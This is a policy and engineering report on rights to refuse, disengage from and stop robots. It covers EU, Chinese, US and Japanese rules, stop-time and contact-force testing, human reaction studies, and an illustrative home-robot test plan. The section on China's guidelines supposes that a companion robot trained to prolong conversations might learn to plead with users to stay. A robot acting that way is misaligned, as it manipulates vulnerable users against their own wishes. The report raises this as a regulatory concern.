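In 2026, the EU narrowed the product category, exempting AI from the high-risk duties if its failure would not create a health or safety risk, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*. The narrower definition of a "safety component" takes effect on 2 August 2028, Digital Policy Alert reports.

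### When the AI Act's duties reach machinery

Most industrial robots and delivery robots are legally machinery, and published accounts differ on when the AI Act's duties apply to them. A commentary on Mondaq gives August 2027, the original date for AI built into products, but tells readers to check whether a proposed delay has become law.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amends the EU's AI Act, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, according to the law firm Cooley. The Act's duties for high-risk AI now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the laws in Section A of Annex I (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

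Article 14 will not apply to machinery as such on either date, because the same law moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B. Section B covers products, including cars, whose AI requirements come through their own legislation. EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk organisation, says the European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) describes this as optional, but *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the German occupational safety and standards body KAN, agrees with EUROGIP that it is mandatory.

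The maker of a factory robot will therefore never have to comply with Article 14 just because the robot is a machine. If the robot also evaluates workers, that function falls under Annex III, and the duties apply to it from 2 December 2027.

The change spares manufacturers a separate assessment under each law, but it could also leave workers with less protection. The AI Act covers fundamental rights as well as safety, while KAN describes the coming rules for machinery as health and safety requirements. For example, a robot that is safe to stand beside can still film people all day.

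### Stops and supervisors under the Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Its Annex III, which is unrelated to the AI Act's list, requires most machines to have at least one emergency stop. The control must be easy to identify, clearly visible and quick to reach. It must stop the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks and, where necessary, trigger protective movements. Releasing the control may permit a restart but must not cause one.

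This wording fits humanoids better than the electrical standard does, because the standard allows only two kinds of emergency stop and both end by cutting the power. A humanoid that squatted before losing power might satisfy the regulation, because the squat is a protective movement that prevents a fall. The regulation also exempts machines for which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. Regulators should read that exemption narrowly, or manufacturers of walking robots could use it to avoid fitting a stop.

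A machine that learns must also stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Where relevant, it must respond appropriately to people's words and gestures and tell its operators what it is going to do and why. A nurse who is told that a robot is about to lift her patient can object before it does. But the duty to explain covers operators, so the patient may find out only by overhearing.

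For autonomous mobile machinery, the regulation requires a supervisory function where relevant. A person supervising several delivery robots from an office, for example, must receive from each robot a complete and accurate view of its operation and alerts to present or impending danger. She may use the function only to stop the robot, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state, and only when she can see the area where it moves, directly or through cameras, and its protective devices are working. If the supervisory function is inactive, the robot must not operate.

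These rules would prevent a company from sending out robots that nobody can reach. They do not require continuous supervision or set a response time, so a robot could alert a supervisor who already has six other robots waiting. They also depend on the robot detecting the problem. A pedestrian who sees that a robot is blocking a ramp has no right under the regulation to contact the supervisor.

People may have less legal protection from robots at home than in public. The Machinery Regulation excludes many household appliances intended for domestic use, which other EU laws cover instead. The exclusion clearly covers washing machines and robot vacuum cleaners, but it is unclear whether it covers a humanoid that folds laundry. If 1X could sell NEO in Europe as a household appliance, the regulation's emergency-stop requirement would not apply to it. The Commission should settle this before such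 robots arrive, preferably by applying the regulation to any machine that can knock over a child.

### China's guidelines for robot developers

On 30 November 2026, China's Ministry of Science and Technology released ethical guidelines for research and development on intelligent robots. The guidelines define these as robots that sense, decide and act flexibly in unstructured or changing surroundings, according to IT之家's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发，明确以人为本等 5 项基本原则*. How much supervision a robot needs depends partly on how autonomous it is.

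Under the guidelines, developers should keep robots under effective human supervision, and people should be able to pause, adjust or terminate their operation. For highly autonomous robots, developers should also define which decisions belong to the robot and which to its supervisor, and specify when a person must confirm an action. Li Tao of Nankai University describes supervision as a practical ability to understand, judge and intervene (quoted in 刘, 2026, *释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线*). This description is close to the purpose of Article 14, but the published accounts of the guidelines give no details of a stop control or how fast it should work.

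The guidelines are more original on the right to disengage. Developers of robots for emotional interaction or long-term companionship should assess whether users might become dependent or find it hard to leave. According to 温 (2026), writing for the state news agency Xinhua in *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发*, developers should provide ways to exit an interaction and to end the relationship. They must not optimise for longer use or stronger emotional attachment.

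An optimisation goal is the measure that a company tries to improve when it trains or adjusts a system. If a companion robot's developers reward longer conversations, the robot may learn to plead with users to keep talking at bedtime, even though no engineer programmed it to. A rule about the goal addresses the cause without requiring proof that anyone meant to manipulate users. But a company could optimise for subscription renewals instead, which would indirectly reward attachment. An inspector would need to see the training records and test what the robot does when someone says goodbye.

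The guidelines are advisory, despite the word "must". *智能机器人研发迎伦理指引 确保人类拥有必要干预和最终控制能力* (谷, 2026) reports that the state published them as a reference for researchers and research institutions. They may still have some effect through the separate rules on AI ethics review that China introduced in April 2026. Review bodies have 30 days to decide on a project and can ask for changes or reject it, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. A committee that follows the guidelines could therefore block a robot with no way to end the relationship, but a user could not rely on the guidelines to demand a way to end it.

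The published accounts also mention no general right to refuse a robot, although China's 2021 norms included one. The guidelines do protect research participants' right to withdraw consent and leave a study.

### China's proposed mandatory standard

Two days later, on 2 December 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced a consultation on a plan to write a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots. According to unwire.hk's *中國擬訂人形機械人倫理標準 限制過度情感陪伴* (2026), the plan is not a finished standard and is not in force. The public could comment from 3 to 9 December.

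According to *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026), the planned standard would require a user to actively confirm intimate physical contact. It would also require a one-touch control that turns off the robot's emotional mode, and would forbid the robot to encourage emotional dependence. While switched on, the robot would have to keep reminding people that it is a robot.

Its privacy rules would require automatic protection in private settings and informed consent to data handling. Robots would have to encrypt biometric data and delete stored data within set time limits. Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* reports that developers, manufacturers, operators, regulators and recyclers would have responsibilities.

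Requiring a robot to get active confirmation before intimate contact would give people an important right to refuse. A robot could no longer treat a patient's stretch as an invitation to wash her. Much depends on the definition of "intimate", which the reports do not give. They also refer to confirmation by the "user", but an owner should not be able to confirm contact on a guest's behalf. The standard would need to cover what happens when a man with dementia cannot give a clear answer, or pushes the robot away although his daughter has agreed.

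The one-touch control would let someone turn off a robot's displays of affection and keep its practical help, but it would not stop the robot's arms. One of the eight other standards in the same consultation covers mechanical safety and may deal with that. Automatic protection in private settings would also have to let a robot use the camera images it needs to help someone out of a bath safely.

The humanoid makers UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot are helping to draft the ethics standard (Stan, 2026, *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*). They know what their robots can do, but UBTech also sells emotional companionship, so it has an interest in how the standard defines "excessive" companionship. Patients, carers and older people should also have a say in that definition. The news aggregator used as the source for AiSeek's *China’s humanoid-robot draft proposes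 one-touch emotional-mode control* (2026) gives an 18-month drafting cycle, so the standard would be finished around the middle of 2028.

China's interim measures on human-like interactive services became binding on 15 July 2026 and place special limits on AI that offers continuing emotional interaction, according to 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*. A companion robot that talks through such a service might have to comply with them now, whether or not the proposed standard is adopted.

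### The United States and Japan

The United States has no federal law that gives people a general right to refuse, leave or stop a robot. The workplace safety agency, OSHA, has no standard specifically for robots and relies on general rules, such as those on guarding machines. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek the recall of a dangerous home robot, but no federal rule requires home robots to be sold with an emergency stop. Surgical robots and cars have their own regulators.

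State laws fill a few of the gaps. Since 2008, Illinois has required private companies to get a person's written release before collecting a voiceprint or a scan of their face geometry, and people can sue over violations. A dinner guest in Chicago could have a claim if a robot's maker scanned her face to recognise her next time, but probably not if the robot only filmed her. California's law on companion chatbots requires operators to remind users they know are children, at least every three hours, to take a break. The law may also cover a robot that builds a lasting relationship through conversation, although its drafters mainly had apps in mind.

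Japan regulates stopping more directly. Since April 2023, its Road Traffic Act has allowed small, remotely operated delivery robots on pavements at up to six kilometres an hour if they have an emergency stop device that meets official criteria. A stop device on the robot's body can help a bystander who has no connection to the company. For robots more generally, Japan has published advice, including AI セーフティ・インスティテュート's *AI ロボティクスに関するセーフティ評価観点ガイド* (2026), a guide to evaluating the safety of robots that use AI.

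### Who enforces the rules

In the EU, national market surveillance authorities can make companies fix, withdraw or recall unsafe products. Under the AI Act, a provider that breaches its duties for high-risk AI systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Anyone may complain to the authority about a breach, but the authority decides what to do, and a complaint will not stop a robot that is blocking the pavement.

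A person injured by a robot can seek compensation. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software and AI as products. According to Mondaq, manufacturers remain liable for defects that their updates cause, and courts can presume a defect when technical complexity makes one too hard to prove. This gives companies a reason to make robots stop reliably, but someone whom a robot merely held against her will for a minute might have no injury to claim for.

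In China, companies may not make, import or sell products that fail a mandatory standard, so the planned ethics standard would give officials a strong sanction. They would still need a way to check a robot's behaviour. An inspector can test an emotional-mode switch in a shop, but cannot tell there whether the robot encourages dependence after six months in someone's home.

### Rights that no rule secures

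The rules on supervision are the most detailed, perhaps because it is easier to write rules for a company and its staff than for everyone a robot might meet. But the EU texts set no response time for remote staff, while California sets one for answering emergency crews' calls about driverless cars.

The right to stop a robot usually belongs to whoever operates or supervises it. The Machinery Regulation requires a reachable stop button, but manufacturers may position it for an operator's use, and no rule requires them to label it for passers-by. Japan's rule on delivery robots comes closest to giving the public a right to stop a robot, but it covers only that narrow class of machine.

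The right to refuse in these laws and draft standards mostly covers a company's use of a person's data. The GDPR gives people in Europe some control over recordings, and China's planned standard would add control over intimate touch. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly wanted care-home residents to be able to choose a human carer, but no binding rule described here guarantees them one.

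China's advisory guidelines describe the right to disengage most clearly. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that seriously distort people's decisions, but only if they cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A robot that delays someone's bedtime by a minute and a half would probably fall outside the ban. Legislators could avoid having to decide whether each delay is harmful by requiring robots to end an interaction when the user says goodbye.

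### Whether the law should prescribe particular controls

Manufacturers reasonably object that detailed rules burden small companies and lock in current designs. A start-up may have to pay for legal advice, tests and an outside assessment before it has sold a robot, while a large company can spread these costs over thousands of robots. The EU has responded by extending some relief for small firms to somewhat larger ones. It also delayed the high-risk duties so that technical standards and other support would be ready first, according to the European Parliament's summary of the amendments.

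A rule can also require the wrong mechanism, such as a power cut for a walking humanoid. The Machinery Regulation avoids this by specifying the result and letting engineers choose the method.

A broad requirement can cost more to meet than a specific one. A small company can fit a red stop button in an afternoon, but proving that people can "effectively oversee" its robot may take months of testing and an expensive consultant. Technical standards can help by giving the company one accepted way to comply, while allowing others to prove that a different design works as well.

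China's proposed emotional-mode switch would be difficult to design because a language model has no separate part for affection that an engineer can disconnect. The manufacturer would have to create a neutral manner of speaking and check that the robot kept to it, even when a lonely user asked it not to. This is feasible but takes more work than adding the switch itself. The standard should therefore define what the robot must stop doing, such as expressing loneliness or asking the user to stay, and require tests for that behaviour.

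The case for prescribing a design is stronger for controls that people must find in a hurry. If every public robot had the same clearly labelled stop button, a pedestrian who had used one could use any other. The law can standardise the button and the word "stop" while leaving engineers free to decide how the robot stops moving. It should also require a new check after any update that changes how the robot moves or responds to people. China's guidelines already call for developers to reassess risks after major changes.

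### The rules compared

The table includes the main rules on general human control, with narrower ones where they fill a gap.

| Rule | Right it protects | Who is bound | Legal force | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Supervise; a supervisor's power to stop | Providers of high-risk AI | Binding law, not yet applicable | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in Section A products |
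| EU Machinery Regulation | Stop; supervise autonomous mobile machines | Mainly manufacturers | Binding law, not yet applicable | 20 January 2027; further AI requirements due by 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, ban on harmful manipulation | Disengage, in serious cases | Providers and users of AI systems | Binding | Since 2 February 2025 |
| GDPR | Refuse some uses of personal data; withdraw consent | Organisations that handle the data | Binding | Since 25 May 2018 |
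| China's robot research guidelines | Stop; disengage; supervise | Addressed to researchers and developers | Advisory | 30 November 2026 |
| China's planned humanoid ethics standard | Refuse intimate contact and data use; turn off emotional mode | Developers, manufacturers, operators and others | Proposal for a mandatory standard | Comments 3–9 December 2026; text perhaps in mid-2028 |
| Illinois biometric privacy law | Refuse face scans and voiceprints | Private companies | Binding | Since 2008 |
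| Japan's Road Traffic Act | Stop a pavement delivery robot | Operators of small remotely operated robots | Binding | Since April 2023 |

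## How the rights are tested

A law that gives people the power to stop a robot does little good unless somebody checks that they can. The checks have to establish whether the control works, whether the people near the robot can use it, and whether they still have a real choice after living with the robot for months. Engineers have good methods for testing the control, but there is much less research on the other two questions, and most of it comes from short laboratory sessions.

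### Measuring a stop and a collision

To measure stopping time, an engineer runs the robot at a set speed, triggers the emergency stop, and records how long the motors take to stop and how far the arm travels in that time. Epson's *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance at Emergency Stop*, an appendix to a robot manual, graphs the results for each model at 100%, 66% and 33% speed. A buyer can put these figures into the separation formula.

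A walking robot needs a different stop test from an arm that repeats a programmed path. Its stopping time depends on its posture, so a tester should trigger the stop at many random moments and report the slowest result as well as the average.

For robots that may touch people, testers also measure contact force. IFA, the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, developed an instrument for the robot to hit. According to IFA, springs and plastic pads imitate the softness of a particular body part, while sensors record the total force and how the pressure is distributed. Testers need both measurements because a sharp edge can injure someone with little force. The standard for industrial robots also distinguishes between a body part that the robot clamps and one that it only pushes aside, according to IBF Solutions.

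The test methods in ISO (2023) cover robots for professional use. They exclude consumer and medical robots, although testers may apply them there, so makers of home robots can use the methods but the document doesn't require them to. Mike Kalil reports that the lawsuit against Figure alleges its F.02 humanoid produced more than 20 times the force at which people feel pain. Figure denies the suit's allegations. The obvious way to settle the one about force would be for an independent laboratory to publish a measurement.

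### What a performance level means

Performance levels a to e correspond to rates of dangerous failure, meaning failures that leave a safety function unable to protect anyone. The table converts the rates in IFA (2017) into years of continuous running.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Average years per failure |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 | 1 to 11 |
| b | 3 to 10 | 11 to 38 |
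| c | 1 to 3 | 38 to 114 |
| d | 0.1 to 1 | 114 to 1,140 |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1,140 to 11,400 |

If 10,000 industrial robots ran continuously with emergency stops built to level c, the default, between about 90 and 260 of those stops would fail each year. A failure hurts someone only if they need the stop before anybody notices the fault, so owners should test the button regularly.

Such failure rates are too low to confirm by watching a few robots. To show with 95% confidence that a stop fails less than once in a million hours, a tester would need about three million hours without a failure, which would take 100 robots running day and night more than three years. Engineers therefore calculate the rate, as Siemens did for its stop circuit. IFA warns that good figures are no help if the designer has made a basic mistake or someone uses the machine in the wrong surroundings.

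Engineers choose the level a machine needs by asking how badly it could injure someone, how often or how long people are exposed to the danger, and whether they could avoid it. IFA gives the example of a paper-cutting guillotine. It can amputate a hand, its operator reaches under the blade constantly, and the blade falls too fast to dodge, so its safety functions need level e. The same reasoning seems to apply to a robot lifting a patient, who could be badly hurt, is in its arms throughout the lift and cannot get away. The industrial default of level c would be too low for the patient's emergency stop.

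### Who certifies

ISO writes standards but does not certify robots. Many manufacturers assess their own machines, and others pay a testing organisation. On 7 September 2026, the EU listed the 2025 editions of ISO 10218 in its Official Journal. According to IBF Solutions, the law now presumes that an industrial robot built to these standards is safe in the respects they cover.

The German testing organisation TÜV Rheinland certified a humanoid robot called Mornine under EU rules in 2025. The certificates covered mechanical, electrical and functional safety, radio equipment and cybersecurity (Robotics and Automation News, 2025). In March 2026, the American company UL Solutions issued its first certificate for a robot in a public environment to Tally, which scans supermarket shelves (UL Solutions, 2026). The evaluation included fire and electric shock risks and safe movement around people.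 The announcement does not mention whether a shopper can stop the robot.

ISO has also revised ISO 13482, its safety standard for service robots in personal and commercial use. By June 2026 the new edition was a final draft awaiting approval.

### Whether people can stop a robot in time

Few experiments seem to have measured how quickly people can halt a robot, and the most direct ones date from the 1980s. In *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (Helander, Karwan and Etherton, 1987), nine men watched a robot arm move back and forth and pressed a button if it went past its usual turning point. When the arm moved at 45 centimetres per second, they took about 0.25 seconds to react and it overran by 10.9 centimetres. At 15 centimetres per second, the arm overran by only 6 centimetres, although the men took 0.4 seconds to react because a slow overrun is harder to notice.

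These men had practised and were waiting for the robot to go wrong. Helander and colleagues also describe a Japanese experiment in which people pressed a button to raise a robot's arm and it moved towards them instead. They took 0.53 seconds on average to press stop, and the researchers allowed 1.42 seconds to cover slower reactions. Helander and colleagues called the industry's speed limit for work close to a robot, 25 centimetres per second, "clearly arbitrary". ISO 10218-2 still uses that limit for reduced-speed operation. In 1.42 seconds, an arm at that speed travels about 36 centimetres, which is more than the 20 to 30 centimetres that may separate it from a programmer's face.

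The position of a stop button makes a small difference to someone who knows where it is. In *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, Collins (1989) tested twelve young men who had never worked with robots and had each practised 20 stops. They pressed a button on a handheld controller when an industrial robot moved erratically. The average reach time ranged from 0.11 seconds for an inch-wide button on the front to 0.17 seconds for a half-inch button on the left side. The timer started only when the hand began to move, so these figures exclude the time needed to notice the problem and decide to act. A visitor who has to search for the button will lose far more time than the 0.06 seconds separating these averages.

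Observations in recent studies help explain why people might stop a robot late. *Somatic Safety* (2025) describes workshops in which dancers moved with robot arms while other people held stop buttons. One button holder pressed hers when an arm came close to a dancer's thigh. She was unsure whether she had pressed it properly, and she worried about interrupting a dancer who was having a great time. A participant in *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025) complained that the emergency stop was badly placed.

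Beginners may also wait for the wrong signs before intervening. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices supervising a robot relied on clear signs of trouble, such as the robot stopping or making no progress, but these signs would be absent if a robot were rolling smoothly towards a child.

Some people cannot press a robot's stop button. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) describes a home robot whose stop button is on its head, where a researcher or caregiver can press it. During the study, the robot's arm and wrist touched the user's torso after a control error. The user was unhurt, partly because the motors stop when they meet too much resistance. This robot would fail any test that required its user to press the button.

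*Towards Cognitive Robots That People Accept in Their Home* (2022) describes a promising design for future tests. Participants watch a robot attempt nine tasks, with an overall success rate of 80%, and may press a red button if it seems unsafe, if they feel uncomfortable or if they expect it to fail. The researchers record whether and when they press. Under this design, discomfort is reason enough to stop a robot, but testers should also ask why each person pressed, because fixing a robot that is clumsy requires different changes from fixing one that frightens people.

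### Checking what people understood

Someone can feel well informed about a robot and still misunderstand what they have agreed to. Steven Joffe and colleagues found this gap in medicine in 2001 when they surveyed 207 people in cancer trials. Of these, 90% were satisfied with the consent process, but 70% did not recognise that the treatment was unproven.

The same method would suit robots. A tester can ask a guest whether anyone outside the home can see her, and what the robot will do with the glass it is holding if she says "stop", instead of asking whether the host explained everything. The tester can then check her answers against the robot's connection and behaviour. One person in the eye-tracking study was unsure whether looking at a different object would cancel the robot's task. A question beforehand would have revealed that confusion.

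A quiz cannot show that someone agreed freely, since a cleaner may answer every question correctly and still have agreed only because she was afraid of losing her job. A tester should ask her about that separately, without her employer in the room.

### Choice over months of use

Glawe, Schmeckel and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on people's autonomy and sense of agency around robots. They searched five databases, found 728 records and kept 22 studies, published between 2011 and early 2024. Fifteen used questionnaires and five used a timing test, including one that used both. The other three relied on interviews.

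Most of the studies of autonomy drew on self-determination theory, a theory of motivation that defines autonomy as acting willingly and in line with one's own values. The timing test measures sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. A person presses a key, hears a tone a moment later and estimates the gap between them. People tend to judge the gap to be shorter when they feel they caused the tone, an effect called intentional binding.

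Studies of how robots affect people's sense of control have had mixed results. In two experiments, people felt less agency when they did a task with a robot than when they did it alone. A robot in an educational game for children with diabetes increased their sense of autonomy by letting them continue or pause, acknowledging their mood and using situations from their own lives, but another robot that offered choices made no difference. People who worked with robots reported more autonomy when the robot helped as needed than when it helped constantly or not at all. These results suggest that choices help when they matter to the person. Choosing whether a robot folds socks or towels first, for example, gives its owner little control over life with it.

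The review contains almost no evidence about months of use. People dealt with an actual robot in 14 of the 22 studies and watched videos in five. Most of the research was short and took place in laboratories. Only two sets of interviews covered longer-term life with robots, and in one set people were imagining the effects. One study included a question that could have revealed whether people would take up a robot freely, but its results didn't show this. Glawe and colleagues searched only until May 2024, so later studies may have filled some of these gaps.

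### Feeling in control and being in control

Nearly all these studies measured how much control people felt, which can differ from how much they had. A person is in control if the robot does something different when she tells it to. In one experiment in the review, people who watched a robotic hand make a movement like their own felt more agency, although watching gave them no power over the hand.

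In another experiment, a delivery robot displayed the predicted path of an approaching pedestrian. The pedestrians felt less in control, as if they had to follow the path, although they could walk wherever they liked. When the robot displayed its own path instead, they felt more in control. This feeling had some basis, because they also had better information about where to step.

It is dangerous for people to feel in control of a robot when they are not. An owner with a stop button in an app may feel in control until she presses it during a Wi-Fi failure and the robot keeps moving. Conversely, a patient in a robot's arms may feel helpless because nobody has told her that it will put her down if she asks. A demonstration beforehand would help her.

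Trust ratings also do not show whether the control people feel matches the control they have. *The influence of robot autonomy on sense of control and trust* (2026) reports experiments in which people's trust in a robot was unrelated to how much control they felt. A tester should therefore have people try to refuse, leave or stop the robot, record what it does, and then ask how much control they felt. If they report plenty of control over a robot that ignored them, the design is misleading and needs to change.

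### When an update makes a test out of date

A test result applies only to the software the robot was running at the time. *The Future Of Physical AI Will Be Built On Trust*, an opinion article in Automation World, points out that an update can change how a product moves long after someone bought it. An update may install a new learned controller, for example, so a pass does not establish that later versions are safe.

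Factories face a similar question when they modernise old machines. According to IFA, someone must judge whether the work is an essential change. If it is, the machine must meet the same requirements as a new one. Robot makers could apply this idea to software by deciding in advance which changes require which tests.

A new speech model could affect whether the robot understands "stop" or how it responds to "goodnight", so the maker should repeat those tests. A new movement model could make the arm faster or take it into positions from which it stops badly, so the maker should measure stopping time and contact force again. If an update lets more people see through the camera, the maker should check again what guests understand. Updating a learned model can also change behaviour unintentionally, so the maker should run a short sample of every test after each such update.

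Companies that update robots every few weeks will object to the cost of testing, but they can automate much of the work by having robots on a test rig stop hundreds of times overnight. The reliability calculated for a separate, locked emergency circuit also stays valid if an update does not change the circuit, which is another reason to keep it separate. Urgent security repairs should not have to wait for these tests, but companies can release them without adding new movements. The robot's app should show which software version passed and when.

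### An illustrative test plan for a home robot

The following is an illustrative test plan for a home robot that tidies, talks and sometimes has a remote operator. Its pass marks do not come from any standard. None of the participants owns the robot or works for its maker, and all have agreed to take part.

| Right | Participant | Task | Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 60 dinner guests, one at a time | Refuse the robot's help and any remote viewing | Contact after refusal; time until remote viewing ends; whether the guest knows if anyone is watching | No contact; viewing always ends within 10 seconds; 57 of 60 answer correctly |
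| Disengage | An older relative in each of 20 households | Say goodbye to the robot once a week for 26 weeks | What the robot says and does in the next minute | One short farewell and no following, all 520 times; one safety warning allowed |
| Stop | 60 cleaners on their first visit | Stop the robot before it reaches a child-sized dummy | Whether it halts in time; whether it obeys each order | 57 of 60 succeed; the robot obeys every order |

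The guest takes the refusal test because she did not choose the robot and cannot see its settings. She receives a card with instructions to keep the robot from touching her or her plate, and to end any remote viewing, without the host's help. An operator is connected during half the visits, so a guest who guesses whether anyone is watching will be right only about half the time. The plan allows three wrong answers because someone will misread even a clear signal. It allows no contact after a refusal because nothing justifies contact once she has said no. Even 60 visits without contact are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 5%, so passing is a minimum requirement.

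The relative takes the test of disengagement because he lives with the robot and may become attached to it, although somebody else bought it. The test lasts six months, which is long enough for updates and habits to change how he and the robot behave. To limit the intrusion, the robot records only the minute after each goodbye. After three months and again after six, a researcher offers him a week without the robot, with a visiting carer doing the same work. The maker fails this part if anyone who accepts has to wait more than two days or pay for the carer. Someone who declines may just like the robot, so declining does not count against it.

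The cleaner takes the stop test because she may be alone with the robot and has had no training. She knows the visit includes a safety test, but not when it will happen or how to stop the robot. The robot carries an empty pan at half a metre per second towards a soft dummy three metres away, which gives her six seconds to notice, find a control and use it. An engineer stands by with a separate stop. If more than three cleaners fail, the button or its label needs redesigning, but the robot fails if it ignores even one order.

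Even if 57 of 60 people pass the stop test, the true failure rate could be about 12%, and the average could be good when one group always fails. The maker should therefore repeat the test with 60 people who use wheelchairs or cannot speak, and require the same pass mark. An independent laboratory should recruit all the participants, because a company could easily choose people who already know where the button is. The laboratory should publish the failures as well as the passes.
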